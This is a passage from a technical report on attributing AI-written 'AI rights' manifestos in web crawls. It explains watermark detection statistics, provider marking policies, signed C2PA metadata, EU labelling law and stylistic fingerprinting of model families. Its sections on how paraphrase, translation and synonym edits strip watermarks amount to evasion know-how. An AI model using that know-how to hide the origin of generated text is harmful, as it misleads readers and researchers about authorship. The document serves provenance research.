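*z* is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected by chance. In a 200-token post with γ = 0.25, a person who doesn't know the key would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A post with 90 green tokens has a *z* of about 6.5, and a count that high would occur by chance in roughly one text in 1.5 billion.

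Now suppose someone rewrites the last 140 tokens in their own words. The remaining 60 tokens include about 27 green ones, and the new tokens add about 35 by chance, for a total of 62 and a *z* of about 2.0. Scattering the replacements through the post would lower *z* further, to about 0.6. Each green list depends on the previous token, and only about 18 of the original tokens would still follow their original neighbour.

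Length matters as much as editing. An untouched post of 25 tokens with the same 45% green rate scores only about 2.3. Unmarked text around a watermarked post also lowers the score. If the 200-token post sits on a forum page with 800 tokens of human replies, the whole page scores about 2.9. Researchers should therefore separate posts from replies before testing for a watermark, as they should before running a detector.

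The formula also assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. A human-written manifesto that repeats "the flame remembers" twenty times would get a high score if those words happened to be green. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) avoids this in its own scheme by counting each distinct combination of context and text only once, a rule taken from earlier work on watermarks.

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

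Green lists make some words more likely at the expense of others. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, instead chooses each token by a tournament among several candidates drawn from the model's usual probabilities. The same token can be drawn more than once. The key and the last few tokens determine a pseudorandom digit, 0 or 1, for each token in each round. Candidates compete in pairs, with 1 beating 0 and ties broken at random. The winners go on to the next round until one token is left.

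Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose the program draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "grey" has a 0 and the other two words have a 1, so "overcast" and "windy" each eliminate a copy of "grey". In the second round, "overcast" has a 0 and "windy" has a 1, so the model writes "windy". A detector with the key later recovers the two digits for "windy", which are both 1, and averages such digits over the whole text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

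How much more depends on how free the model's choices were. If *c* is the chance that two draws give the same token, the winner of a single round has an average digit of

1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

For three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, *c* is 0.38 and the average is 0.655. When only one word fits, as with "Mathematica" after "Newton's *Principia*", *c* is close to 1 and the average stays close to 0.5, so the word carries almost no mark. Without knowledge of the key, either of two draws is equally likely to win, so the tournament leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average.

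A persona file could weaken the watermark in the same way. If it makes the model recite a fixed creed, the model has few choices of words, so the recited part of the post would carry little evidence of the watermark.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, divides the vocabulary into blocks, uses the key to give the blocks random numbers, and makes blocks with high numbers more likely. It limits how far the key can settle each choice, so that some of the model's ordinary randomness remains. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this construction costs after heavy editing. In a text of *n* tokens, let *n*^(−*p*) be the share of tokens that still carry the mark, and let *n*^(−*q*) be the typical chance that the next token is not the likeliest one. With a fixed number of the random values that textGrain uses for each block, they proved that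 as texts grow longer, detection is possible only if

*p* + *q* < 1/2

For Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key fully determines each choice, the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1. In a text of 10,000 tokens with a typical uncertainty of 10%, *q* is 0.25, so more than about 10% of the marked tokens would have to survive under textGrain, compared with about 3% under Gumbel-max. The conditions are scaling laws that leave out constant factors, so these percentages only illustrate the difference.

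### Which providers mark their text

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and said that the marks apply worldwide, including to text that developers get through Anthropic's API (its interface for programs) or through cloud companies. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that the mark is on by default and that users can't turn it off. But for six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when someone changes the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. People who run AI agents can often change those settings.

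Anthropic offers its detector for Claude's watermark only in a private preview, which is open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and some businesses that must check their own output. A researcher studying AI rights claims could therefore apply for access, but an ordinary reader could not.

OpenAI's coverage is narrower. On 5 October 2026 it announced that the textGrain watermark would reach ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. Under that plan, a manifesto that ChatGPT writes for a user in the US carries no watermark. OpenAI gives detector access case by case to approved researchers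 and expert organisations. It restricts access partly because of weak results on short, mathematical and translated text, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*.

Google built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. It has also released the code, so anyone can mark and test text with their own key, but testing Gemini's output would require Google's key. Other large developers have signed the EU code of practice on marking and will add their own watermarks, according to Anthropic.

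Watermark detection largely misses text from open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Google describes SynthID-Text as a logits processor, a piece of software that adjusts the model's scores while it generates text. Because this software adds the watermark, rather than the model's weights, someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave it out. If they use the watermark with their own key, no provider's detector would recognise it.

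Most of the known rights claims are too old to carry these marks. The Reddit manifestos of 2025 came mainly from ChatGPT 4o, more than a year before OpenAI announced textGrain. OpenAI had built an earlier text watermark by 2024 but held it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector*. Anthropic began marking text with the models it launched from August 2026, about six months after Moltbook opened. Adding watermarks to older Claude models affects only what they write from then on. Searching earlier crawls for watermarks would therefore miss almost all the manifestos in them.

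### Thresholds for a whole crawl

Searching a whole crawl requires either each provider's key and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the use of its detector. It also requires a far stricter threshold than most published tests use. The table shows how many of a billion unmarked pages would exceed each of three thresholds under one key. The normal approximation is the usual shortcut, and the exact figures are for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25. The last column gives the length at which texts with 45% green tokens reach the threshold on average, so about half of them would still fall short at that length.

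| Threshold | False alarms, normal approximation | False alarms, exact | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* = 4 | 32,000 | 62,000 | 75 |
| *z* = 5 | 290 | 1,100 | 117 |
| *z* = 6 | 1 | 9 | 169 |

Each additional key adds its own false alarms, so testing for six providers' keys at *z* = 4 would produce about 190,000, even by the more favourable approximation. Selecting pages by subject first avoids most of these. The example search in an earlier section ended with 45,000 passages, and testing them at *z* = 4 would produce fewer than three false alarms per key, even at the exact rate.

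OpenAI's published results use a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10 million false alarms in a billion pages. At that rate, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, and in far fewer on mathematics. A stricter threshold would certainly miss more marked passages. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts were normally distributed with equal spread, raising the threshold from the 1% level to *z* = 4 would cut the 80% and 95% to about 20% and 49%. The real distributions probably differ, since some texts leave the model much more choice than others.

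A detector may need the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text as well as the watermark key. Qwen2.5, for example, treats "watermark" as a single token, while TinyLlama splits it into "wat", "erm" and "ark". A detector with the wrong tokenizer splits the text into different tokens and therefore looks up the wrong random numbers. In Wang and Li's tests on unedited text, at a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text's detection rate was 100% with the original model's tokenizer and averaged 0.6% with five others, which is no better than chance.

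Trying several tokenizers helps only if the right one is among them, and it produces more false positives. Wang and Li flagged a text if any of six tokenizers gave a positive result, and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5.8%. Dividing the permitted error rate by six restores the 1% rate, but the detector misses more watermarked texts.

Their alternative, ByteMark, bases the watermark on the bytes that computers use to store characters, which are the same whichever model wrote the text. One detector found 99.5% of marked texts from several models without knowing which model had written each. ByteMark would suit a crawl well only if competing providers agreed to share one key. A single leak would then expose every provider's mark, and a positive result would no longer show which provider's model wrote the text.

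Text extraction may cause smaller losses of the same kind. A chatbot usually makes a word bold by putting asterisks around it, and those asterisks are tokens too. Websites turn them into formatting, which Common Crawl's plain-text files then drop. The few tokens after each missing asterisk no longer have the context in which the model generated them. The Reddit personas used bold and italics heavily, so posts in that style could lose a noticeable part of their watermark even if nobody edits them.

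### Watermarks after editing and paraphrase

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. In tests, complete rewrites do remove it, but results vary widely for edits between these two extremes.

Tamim and Khan (2026) report the most pessimistic figures in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, which examines whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. They used Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model, to write 30 texts with the SynthID-Text watermark. They then used a small Qwen model to paraphrase each text many times and kept the paraphrases that stayed close in meaning. In 58 of the 59 cases where the detector had recognised the original, it missed the paraphrase. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as watermarked.

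But the texts were only 50 tokens long, and the detector recognised just 6 of the 30 before any paraphrasing. The 59 cases are therefore almost certainly repeated paraphrases of the same six texts. Six independent failures would be compatible with a true survival rate as high as 39%. The short length also explains much of the low detection rate before paraphrasing. If γ is 0.25, a 50-token green-list text needs 25 green tokens to reach *z* = 4, and even the strong watermark in the earlier example would produce only 22 or 23.

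The threshold accounts for some of the false positives. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 on the SynthID-Text scale, and the detector reported a watermark for any score above 0.53. In 50 tokens, chance can easily move the average that far. A standard typing-test sentence scored 0.57. Paraphrasing raised the score in 18.6% of cases, as one would expect if most of the variation was noise. Tamim and Khan used MarkLLM, an open toolkit, and point out that Google's own system might perform differently. Their results are a good reason to distrust watermark tests on very short posts, but they are weak evidence about tests on longer texts such as manifestos.

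The other results in the table come from longer texts or stronger starting points. Tamim and Khan cite figures from Liang and others, who tested ten watermarks on three models.

| Test | Watermark | Change to the text | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamim and Khan | SynthID-Text, 50 tokens | Paraphrase by a small model | 20% | 1 of 59 paraphrases of detected texts |
| Liang and others | SynthID-Text | Moderate paraphrase | 99.8% | 49.8% |
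| Liang and others | SynthID-Text | Translation | 99.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenAI, reported by Search Engine Journal | textGrain, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | 92% | 66% |
| OpenAI, reported by Search Engine Journal | textGrain, 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | 92% | 17% |

Moderate paraphrase can halve the detections of a watermark that was clear in nearly every text beforehand, and it removes almost all detections of one that was barely detectable. The strength of the rewriting also matters, and in tests by Liang and others, a single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method. Detection also varied widely with the model that wrote the text. With the attack held constant, detection of the green-list mark was 85.8% for one model and 33.4% for another. A watermark's robustness on one model is therefore a weak guide to its robustness on another.

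In schemes that use earlier tokens as context, a few synonyms can cause a steep drop in detection because replacing one token also disrupts the marks on those that follow. If each mark depends on the previous four tokens, a token counts as evidence only when it and those four are unchanged. With 10% of tokens replaced at random, that happens 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. With 25% replaced, the figure falls to 24%. A fixed green list, which is the same at every position, avoids this problem and so should resist scattered edits better. Tamim and Khan tested one such scheme, called Unigram, but it recognised only 5 of 30 unedited texts, so their test can't show whether the advantage holds in longer texts.

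A crawl-wide threshold would greatly reduce OpenAI's detection rates, especially after editing. Under the same normal-curve assumption, a threshold of *z* = 4 would lower the rate on untouched text from 92% to about 39%, and the rates on edited text from 66% to 10% and from 17% to less than 1%. OpenAI reports that textGrain did as well as or better than the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. That doesn't contradict Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who compared textGrain with different methods and studied how detection changes as the surviving share of marked tokens becomes very small.

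The most likely changes to rights claims are ordinary edits and rewrites. A user who corrects a few words in a long manifesto would probably leave enough of the watermark to detect, if the researcher uses a threshold suited to a small set of pages. A user who moves a persona to another company's chatbot and asks for a new version would remove most of the old watermark and, if the second company uses watermarks, add a new one. Pangram's detector withstood paraphrasing much better in the test described earlier, probably because it looks for machine wording in general and any paraphrasing model adds more of it.

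### What a surviving mark establishes

A watermark score above a strict threshold is strong evidence that a system with the watermark's key chose some of the words. Unlike general detectors, it points to a provider, though not necessarily to a model. Anthropic says its test gives the likelihood that Claude was partly responsible for a text, but doesn't say that it can tell Opus from Sonnet. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

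A watermark also does not show how much the model contributed. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, it chooses few words, and the mark may be too faint to detect. This is useful because Pangram flagged more than half of human essays after a model made minor corrections. If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word of the new version, so the whole text carries the mark even though every argument is the person's own.

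Watermarks can also be forged. Tamim and Khan cite work by Yi and others on producing text with a false watermark under all three of the schemes they tested. Someone who wanted a rights claim to look like the work of a particular company's model would rarely need to forge a watermark, because they could ask that model to write the claim.

The mark may also have come from a different model. When a developer trains a new model on watermarked text, the new model can pick up a slight preference for the words that the key favoured. Researchers call this radioactivity, and *TextSeal2* (2026) cites earlier work on it, *Watermarking makes language models radioactive*. To test for it, a researcher with the key prompts the new model many times and checks whether its output contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. Such a trace would show that some of the provider's text was in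 the training data, but not that the data included rights claims. A few thousand manifestos in a crawl of billions of pages would probably leave no measurable trace. Tamim and Khan also cite a demonstration by Pan and others that developers can remove the mark when they train one model on another's output.

The absence of a mark proves very little, because the text may come from a person, an open-weight model, a ChatGPT user outside the EU, an older model, or a marked model whose output someone later rewrote.

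Even a clear watermark doesn't show whose view a text expresses, because it can be just as strong whether the operator asked the model an open question, told it to plead for AI rights, or gave it the argument to make.

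## Labels, signed metadata and provider records

A watermark can link a text to a provider, but it contains nothing about the user or the prompt. Those details are sometimes available outside the wording, in a label from the poster, a signed file, a chat page on the provider's own site, or the provider's stored outputs. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence of origin attached when a text is created from evidence that an investigator infers later by comparing texts. Attached evidence is stronger, but people and software can remove it, and a crawl's text extraction discards much of it.

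### Labels from posters and platforms

The simplest record is the poster's own statement, such as "written by my AI" or a byline with the persona's name. It is ordinary text, so a crawl's plain-text files include it.

Human-written satire and role play carry the same label as model-written posts. A person who writes a robot's plea as a joke will probably sign it with the robot's name. In the earlier example, models wrote 100 of 10,000 posts. If half of those and one in 200 of the 9,900 human posts carry a label, about half of the labels are wrong. A label is better evidence on a blog that documents months of chats with a persona than on a fiction forum.

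A model's name is even less reliable. "ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many models, and a user may not know which one answered. Someone who moves a persona to another company's chatbot may keep the old byline. Asking the chatbot doesn't reliably identify the model, because a model can learn another chatbot's way of introducing itself from its training data.

Platforms sometimes add their own AI flags. A flag might come from a box the poster ticked, from metadata in the upload or from a detector, and readers often can't tell which. If it came from a detector, it adds little information beyond what a similar detector would give when run on the text. Many flags are also icons or attributes in the page's code, so they are missing from the crawl's plain-text files.

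### Signed manifests

C2PA is an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that a generative model produced it. Software wraps the assertions in a claim and signs it with the signer's credential. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

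A hash, a short code computed from the bytes of the text, ties the manifest to the content. Changing a single letter produces a different hash. Anyone who receives the text can recompute the hash and check the signature to learn whether the text has changed and whose credential signed it, but not whether the assertions are true. A signed statement that a chatbot wrote a manifesto is strong evidence if the chatbot's provider signed it, but if the blogger signed it, it is only the blogger's own claim in a form that reveals tampering.

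Image and video files can hold a manifest, but plain text has only characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification offers three ways around this limit. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. The company wrote the standard's text specification and sells signing services.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Still in the crawl's HTML? | Still in its plain text? |
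|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | After the last visible character | Yes | Probably |
| Marked block | In a comment or the file's opening lines, as a link or encoded data | Yes | Only if the block is part of the visible text |
| HTML element | In the head of the page, as a link or encoded data | Yes | No |

The invisible method converts each byte of the manifest into one of 256 variation selectors. These characters have no shape of their own and normally determine which form of the preceding symbol is displayed, such as the plain or coloured version of an emoji. A 5,000-byte manifest becomes 5,000 invisible characters, about twice the number of visible characters in a 400-word post.

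Researchers can search for these manifests by the fixed sequence that opens each one. Searching for any variation selector would return a great many posts with emoji. Researchers have to run the search before cleaning the text for detectors, because a program that strips invisible characters may delete the manifest.

Constable and Hadley (2026), who work on Unicode, object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method uses valid Unicode characters in a way the Unicode Standard doesn't allow. Software that enforces the standard or tidies text might therefore remove the characters. They don't expect the method to disrupt searching or the display of text, a common problem with earlier attempts to hide metadata in control characters.

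Encypher claims that the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting. But they come at the end of the text, so a reader who copies only the first three paragraphs loses them. If the reader copies the whole text and corrects one typo, the manifest remains but the hash no longer matches. Forum software could cause the same mismatch by replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones. A failed check doesn't show how much of the text has changed, and a genuine manifest pasted after an unrelated text would fail in the same way.

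Extraction makes signatures harder to check even when every character survives, because the crawl's plain-text file runs menus, the signed post and replies together. The researcher has to cut out exactly the characters that the signer hashed. If a page contains two signed posts, Encypher's validator reports the second manifest as an error. The HTML method attaches one manifest to the whole page, so on a forum each new reply would break the match unless the site signed the page again.

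C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in an outside repository and recommends this for formats that can't hold them. Changes to a copy of the text then can't damage the manifest, but the researcher needs a link or a search tool to find it.

### Shared chats on a provider's site

Several chatbots let users publish a conversation at an address on the provider's domain. Because the provider's server supplies the page, the address ties the text to that service, though not always to a particular model. The page usually includes the user's messages too, so it can show whether the user requested a plea for AI rights or asked an open question.

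Even this record can mislead, because a user can paste in a speech and tell the chatbot to repeat it word for word. The shared page would show that instruction if it was part of the conversation, but might not if the user had put it in saved settings or the chatbot's memory.

A crawler may also miss the page because no links lead to it or because the provider bars crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it may capture almost nothing from a page that loads its conversation by script. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after private details appeared in search results. Common Crawl's index lists captures by address, so it is easy to count such pages in any one crawl.

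When a manifesto on a blog matches an earlier shared chat word for word, the chat is very good evidence of where the wording came from. If the chat came after the post, the user may have pasted the manifesto into the chatbot.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider could save everything its models write and check a text against those records. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against the paraphrasing tool they had built. A program finds the saved output closest to the text, by meaning or by shared words, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, so the original output usually remains the closest.

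Their test used a store of 15 million outputs and a threshold at which 1% of human texts produced a match. The search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting. DetectGPT, one of several detectors they tested, detected only 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing.

A commercial service would need a far larger store. A chatbot that writes one billion replies a day would produce 15 million in about 22 minutes. Storing the text is manageable, at about 2 terabytes a day if the average reply is 2,000 bytes. False matches are the bigger difficulty, because each additional output is another chance for a human text to resemble something in the store. If ε is the chance that a human text exceeds the threshold against one stored output, and the *N* comparisons are independent, the false-positive rate is

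1 − (1 − ε)^*N*

A rate of 1% with 15 million outputs implies an ε of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With one billion outputs and the same threshold, the rate would be 49%. Real outputs repeat each other, so the rate should rise more slowly than this, but the provider would still need a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. Restricting the search to a range of dates would help when the researcher knows roughly when the post appeared.

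Rights claims could be unusually prone to false matches. Seed prompts lead many chatbots to produce similar manifestos, so a text from one company's model may resemble hundreds of outputs in another company's store. A match also doesn't show who wrote the text first. If a person asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her essay, the store will contain an almost identical output, so the provider would have to compare it with what she typed in.

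That comparison means looking at private conversations. Even a tool that returns only yes or no could let someone test whether a particular confession or business plan had passed through a chatbot. A provider could reduce this risk by limiting the number of searches and rejecting short texts. The records will also be incomplete, because some users will have deleted their chats or chosen a service that keeps none, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no records with any provider.

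Anthropic's and OpenAI's announced tools for checking text look for watermarks. Neither company is known to let outsiders search its stored outputs. For now, a researcher would have to ask each provider separately for its cooperation.

### What the law requires of text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and on deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. The table leaves out exceptions for law enforcement.

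| Who | Duty for text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or agent | Design it to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | This is already obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the user's text or its meaning |
| Deployer who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Human review or editorial control, with someone taking editorial responsibility |
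| Platform that only hosts the text | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels | – |

Most people like the Reddit posters of 2025 would have no duty to label a manifesto today, because the deployer duties don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. Someone who regularly earns money from a newsletter in a persona's voice counts as a professional, and may have to disclose that AI wrote it if nobody takes editorial responsibility for it.

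The provider's duty to mark text applies whoever the user is, even when the text is mixed with human writing. The editing exception should cover a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a person's essay, but not one that writes a manifesto from a prompt. The duty also applies to open-source systems, but not to a developer who releases only a model rather than a complete system.

The marking duty doesn't cover some output, including single words, source code and messages between machines that no person sees. People can read Moltbook, so its posts probably don't fall into that last category. The base64 exchange that Lopez found on Reddit is harder to classify, because the Commission defines text as something people can read and interpret.

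According to the Commission, providers must also design agents to tell the people they deal with that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. An agent that included this in its posts would leave a visible record of its operator, which could help with tracing. The duty doesn't apply when a person copies a chatbot's answer and posts it.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (law firm Faegre Drinker, 2026). Since then the marking duty has applied to both old and new systems, and violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

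Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code asks for signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, which concludes that only C2PA fits the description of the metadata. Keeping a log of outputs, or a registry of compact codes computed from them, is optional, so developers who sign the code don't have to build the kind of search that Krishna and colleagues proposed. Tools for recognising AI text that has lost its marks are also optional because they aren't yet mature enough, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes.

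Signatories also commit to giving the public a way to check for their marks. By 2 February 2027, they must add either a signpost in the content or a shared routing system so that users know which provider's detector to try. The Commission likewise expects detection to be available to anyone who may encounter the text. Anthropic and OpenAI currently limit their watermark detectors to approved groups, which seems narrower than the access described in either document.

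California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, covers only images, video and audio, so it does not help with text. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of mandatory labelling in the United States.

### A labelled post on its way into a crawl

In a hypothetical case, a user publishes a chatbot's 400-word plea for rights on her blog. In the byline, she writes "Written by my AI" and names the model. The text ends with an invisible manifest signed by the provider, and the words "full chat here" link to the shared conversation. The provider also keeps a copy of the output.

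| Version | Byline | Signed manifest | Link to the chat | Match in the provider's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Yes | Yes, and valid | Yes | Yes |
| Copy pasted into a forum | If the reader copies it | If the reader copies the end of the text; valid only if nothing changed | Often lost | Yes |
| Screenshot | If it is in the picture | No | No | Yes, after text recognition |
| Retelling by another person | If she mentions the source | No | If she adds it | Possible |
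| Plain text of the blog post in a crawl | Yes | Probably | The words, but not the address | Yes |

The forum copy is the most likely to mislead. A reader may copy the plea without its byline, so the chatbot's words appear under a human account name. A watermark in the wording would survive, but most other signs of the source would be lost.

The crawl's plain text contains nothing from a screenshot, so a researcher would have to obtain the image separately and run text recognition. This recovers the words but not the invisible characters, because a screenshot preserves only what a person can see.

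A person wrote the retelling, so it should not carry the chatbot's signature. A search of the provider's records might still find the original, because it can compare meaning. Such a match would suggest where the ideas came from, but it would not prove that a machine wrote the wording.

The researcher can recover the blog post's chat link from the crawl's HTML record if the plain-text file still has its header. The byline and perhaps the manifest remain in the plain text unless an earlier cleaning step removed them.

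## Stylistic fingerprints of model families

A rights claim often reaches a crawl with no watermark, label or link to a chat, so its wording is the only evidence of which model wrote it. Models have habits that their developers did not plan, such as a fondness for headings, a stock opening or an understated last line. A fingerprint is a set of such habits that distinguishes one model's output from another's. A researcher collects known output from candidate models and looks for the closest match to the claim. As Liu and colleagues note, the conclusion is generally only probable, because there is no secret key to confirm it.

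### Turning style into numbers

A program has to measure a text's features before comparing the text with others. The table shows the usual features, measured in the invented sentence "I am not asking for worship".

| Features | What the program measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Headings, lists, bold type, punctuation, length of sentences and paragraphs | Six words, no bold type |
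| Grammar | Function words such as "the" and "not", and sequences of parts of speech | Pronoun, auxiliary verb, "not", verb, preposition, noun |
| Words and characters | *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words or characters | "am not", "not asking"; "wor", "ors", "rsh" |
| Embedding | The meaning of the whole text | Close to that of other pleas |

Researchers usually weight *n*-grams by how unusual they are, using a method called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, a word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by the natural logarithm of (all texts / texts that contain the word). If "spiral" occurs six times in a manifesto and appears in one of every 100 texts in the collection, its weight is 6 × ln(100), or about 28. "The" occurs in every text, so its weight is zero however often a model uses it. This is one reason to measure function words separately.

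A classifier then learns from labelled examples which features go with which model. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each candidate *k* a score *s*, which is a weighted sum of the features, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of *k* = e^(*s*ₖ) / (sum of e^(*s*) over all candidates)

Suppose a classifier gives a text scores of 2 for Claude, 1 for GPT and 0 for Gemini, which convert to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If Claude wrote the text but the researcher left Claude off the list of candidates, the same scores give GPT 73% and Gemini 27%. The classifier now picks the wrong model, with a slightly higher probability than it gave the right one, because the probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to 100%.

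In most published tests, each text comes from one of a closed list of candidates. In a web crawl, the writer of a manifesto may not be on the list. It may be a model released last week, a private copy that someone has retrained, or a person.

### What carries the fingerprint

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier to tell their replies apart. After training on 10,000 replies from each system, the classifier identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

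Sun and colleagues removed different features of the replies to find which ones identify the source model. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026), a later paper, reports the results. Accuracy was still 88.9% with the words of each reply in random order, so much of the fingerprint is in word choice rather than word order. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Accuracy was 73.1% from Markdown alone, the asterisks and other marks that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type.

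That last result is less useful for a crawl, because plain-text files lose most of this formatting. But the classifier doesn't depend on it. When Sun and colleagues told four small open models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy on their replies fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Stock openings are another clue. The first token of a reply was enough for about 50% accuracy among the five chat systems, probably because some of them often begin with "Certainly!" or "Based on the text". But a user who posts a manifesto will usually cut such an opening.

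A classifier can also learn how the texts were collected instead of which model wrote them. Żatuchin gathered answers about gifts, brands and companies from five commercial systems, but in one part of the data the collection software had cut off 83.1% of one system's answers mid-sentence. A classifier could have used the broken endings as a clue, so Żatuchin kept only the first 800 characters of each answer. With that limit, a classifier identified the system 97.84% of the time, and one using only 24 formatting statistics did so 95.79% of the time.

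The classifier stayed accurate on new kinds of question, but it failed on Grok when the set-up changed. It correctly attributed none of 120 Grok answers from a part of the collection where the systems could search the web and most of the prompts asked for sources. Żatuchin's records don't include the version of Grok that wrote the earlier answers, so a change of version may have contributed. Training a classifier on replies taken directly from a provider's API and then applying it to blog posts involves a similar change of set-up.

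### Accuracy after paraphrase and clean-up

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) reports the most detailed test of what survives rewriting. The researchers collected replies to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT), so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They then had a language model paraphrase the replies. Separately, they stripped surface cues by cutting words from the beginning and end, removing formatting and punctuation, and lowercasing the text.

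| Text | Layout | Grammar | Words and characters | Embedding | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Surface cues removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrase, then surface cues removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Removing the surface cues halves the accuracy of layout alone. It also lowers the accuracy of the embedding, which suggests that the embedding captures some style as well as meaning. Words and characters are the most informative single group of features in every row of the table.

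A crawl's plain-text file keeps capitals and punctuation, so the loss from text extraction alone should be smaller than in the second row. Removing formatting caused a loss of about four points after the opening and closing words had already been removed. Paraphrase is a greater concern, and an investigator is in a weaker position than these figures suggest, because they don't know which model reworded a given post or whether one did.

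The kind of task affects attribution even more than the rewriting does. When tested on one set of prompts, a classifier trained on the other sets identified the right model for 95.3% of replies that gave arguments or advice and 87.8% of creative ones. It did so for only 35.9% of replies that rewrote a supplied text and 39.4% of those that combined supplied sources. Modarres and colleagues explain that prompts of these last two kinds leave a model less room for its own style. Each figure is based on 40 prompts, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

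The strength of the fingerprint in a rights claim may depend on how much of the content the user supplied. If a user asks an open question and the model answers with a plea, the text resembles arguments and creative writing, and its fingerprint should be fairly strong. If a user supplies his own argument that deleting a persona is like burning a diary and asks for a speech, the task is closer to rewriting, and the fingerprint may be weaker. Two posts could therefore look equally machine-written, yet one could be much easier to trace to its source model.

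Short posts are even harder to trace, and the typical Moltbook post is not much longer than 50 words. With 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was about 22% for extracts from the beginning or middle of a reply and 27% for extracts from the end. Modarres and colleagues found the same pattern in untreated text, with higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that lengthening extracts beyond about 256 tokens helped little.

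Classifiers also transfer poorly between languages. One trained on English replies identified the source of 39.0% of Chinese replies and 34.8% of Persian ones. A researcher tracing a Persian manifesto would do better to train the classifier on Persian text.

### Siblings, students and fine-tuned copies

The eight-family test included only one model from each family, so it doesn't show that a classifier can recognise a whole family. A classifier trained to recognise Claude Haiku 4.5 might not recognise a Claude Opus model. Other tests suggest that families are much easier to identify than individual models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used embeddings and logistic regression on single outputs, and identified the family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6%.

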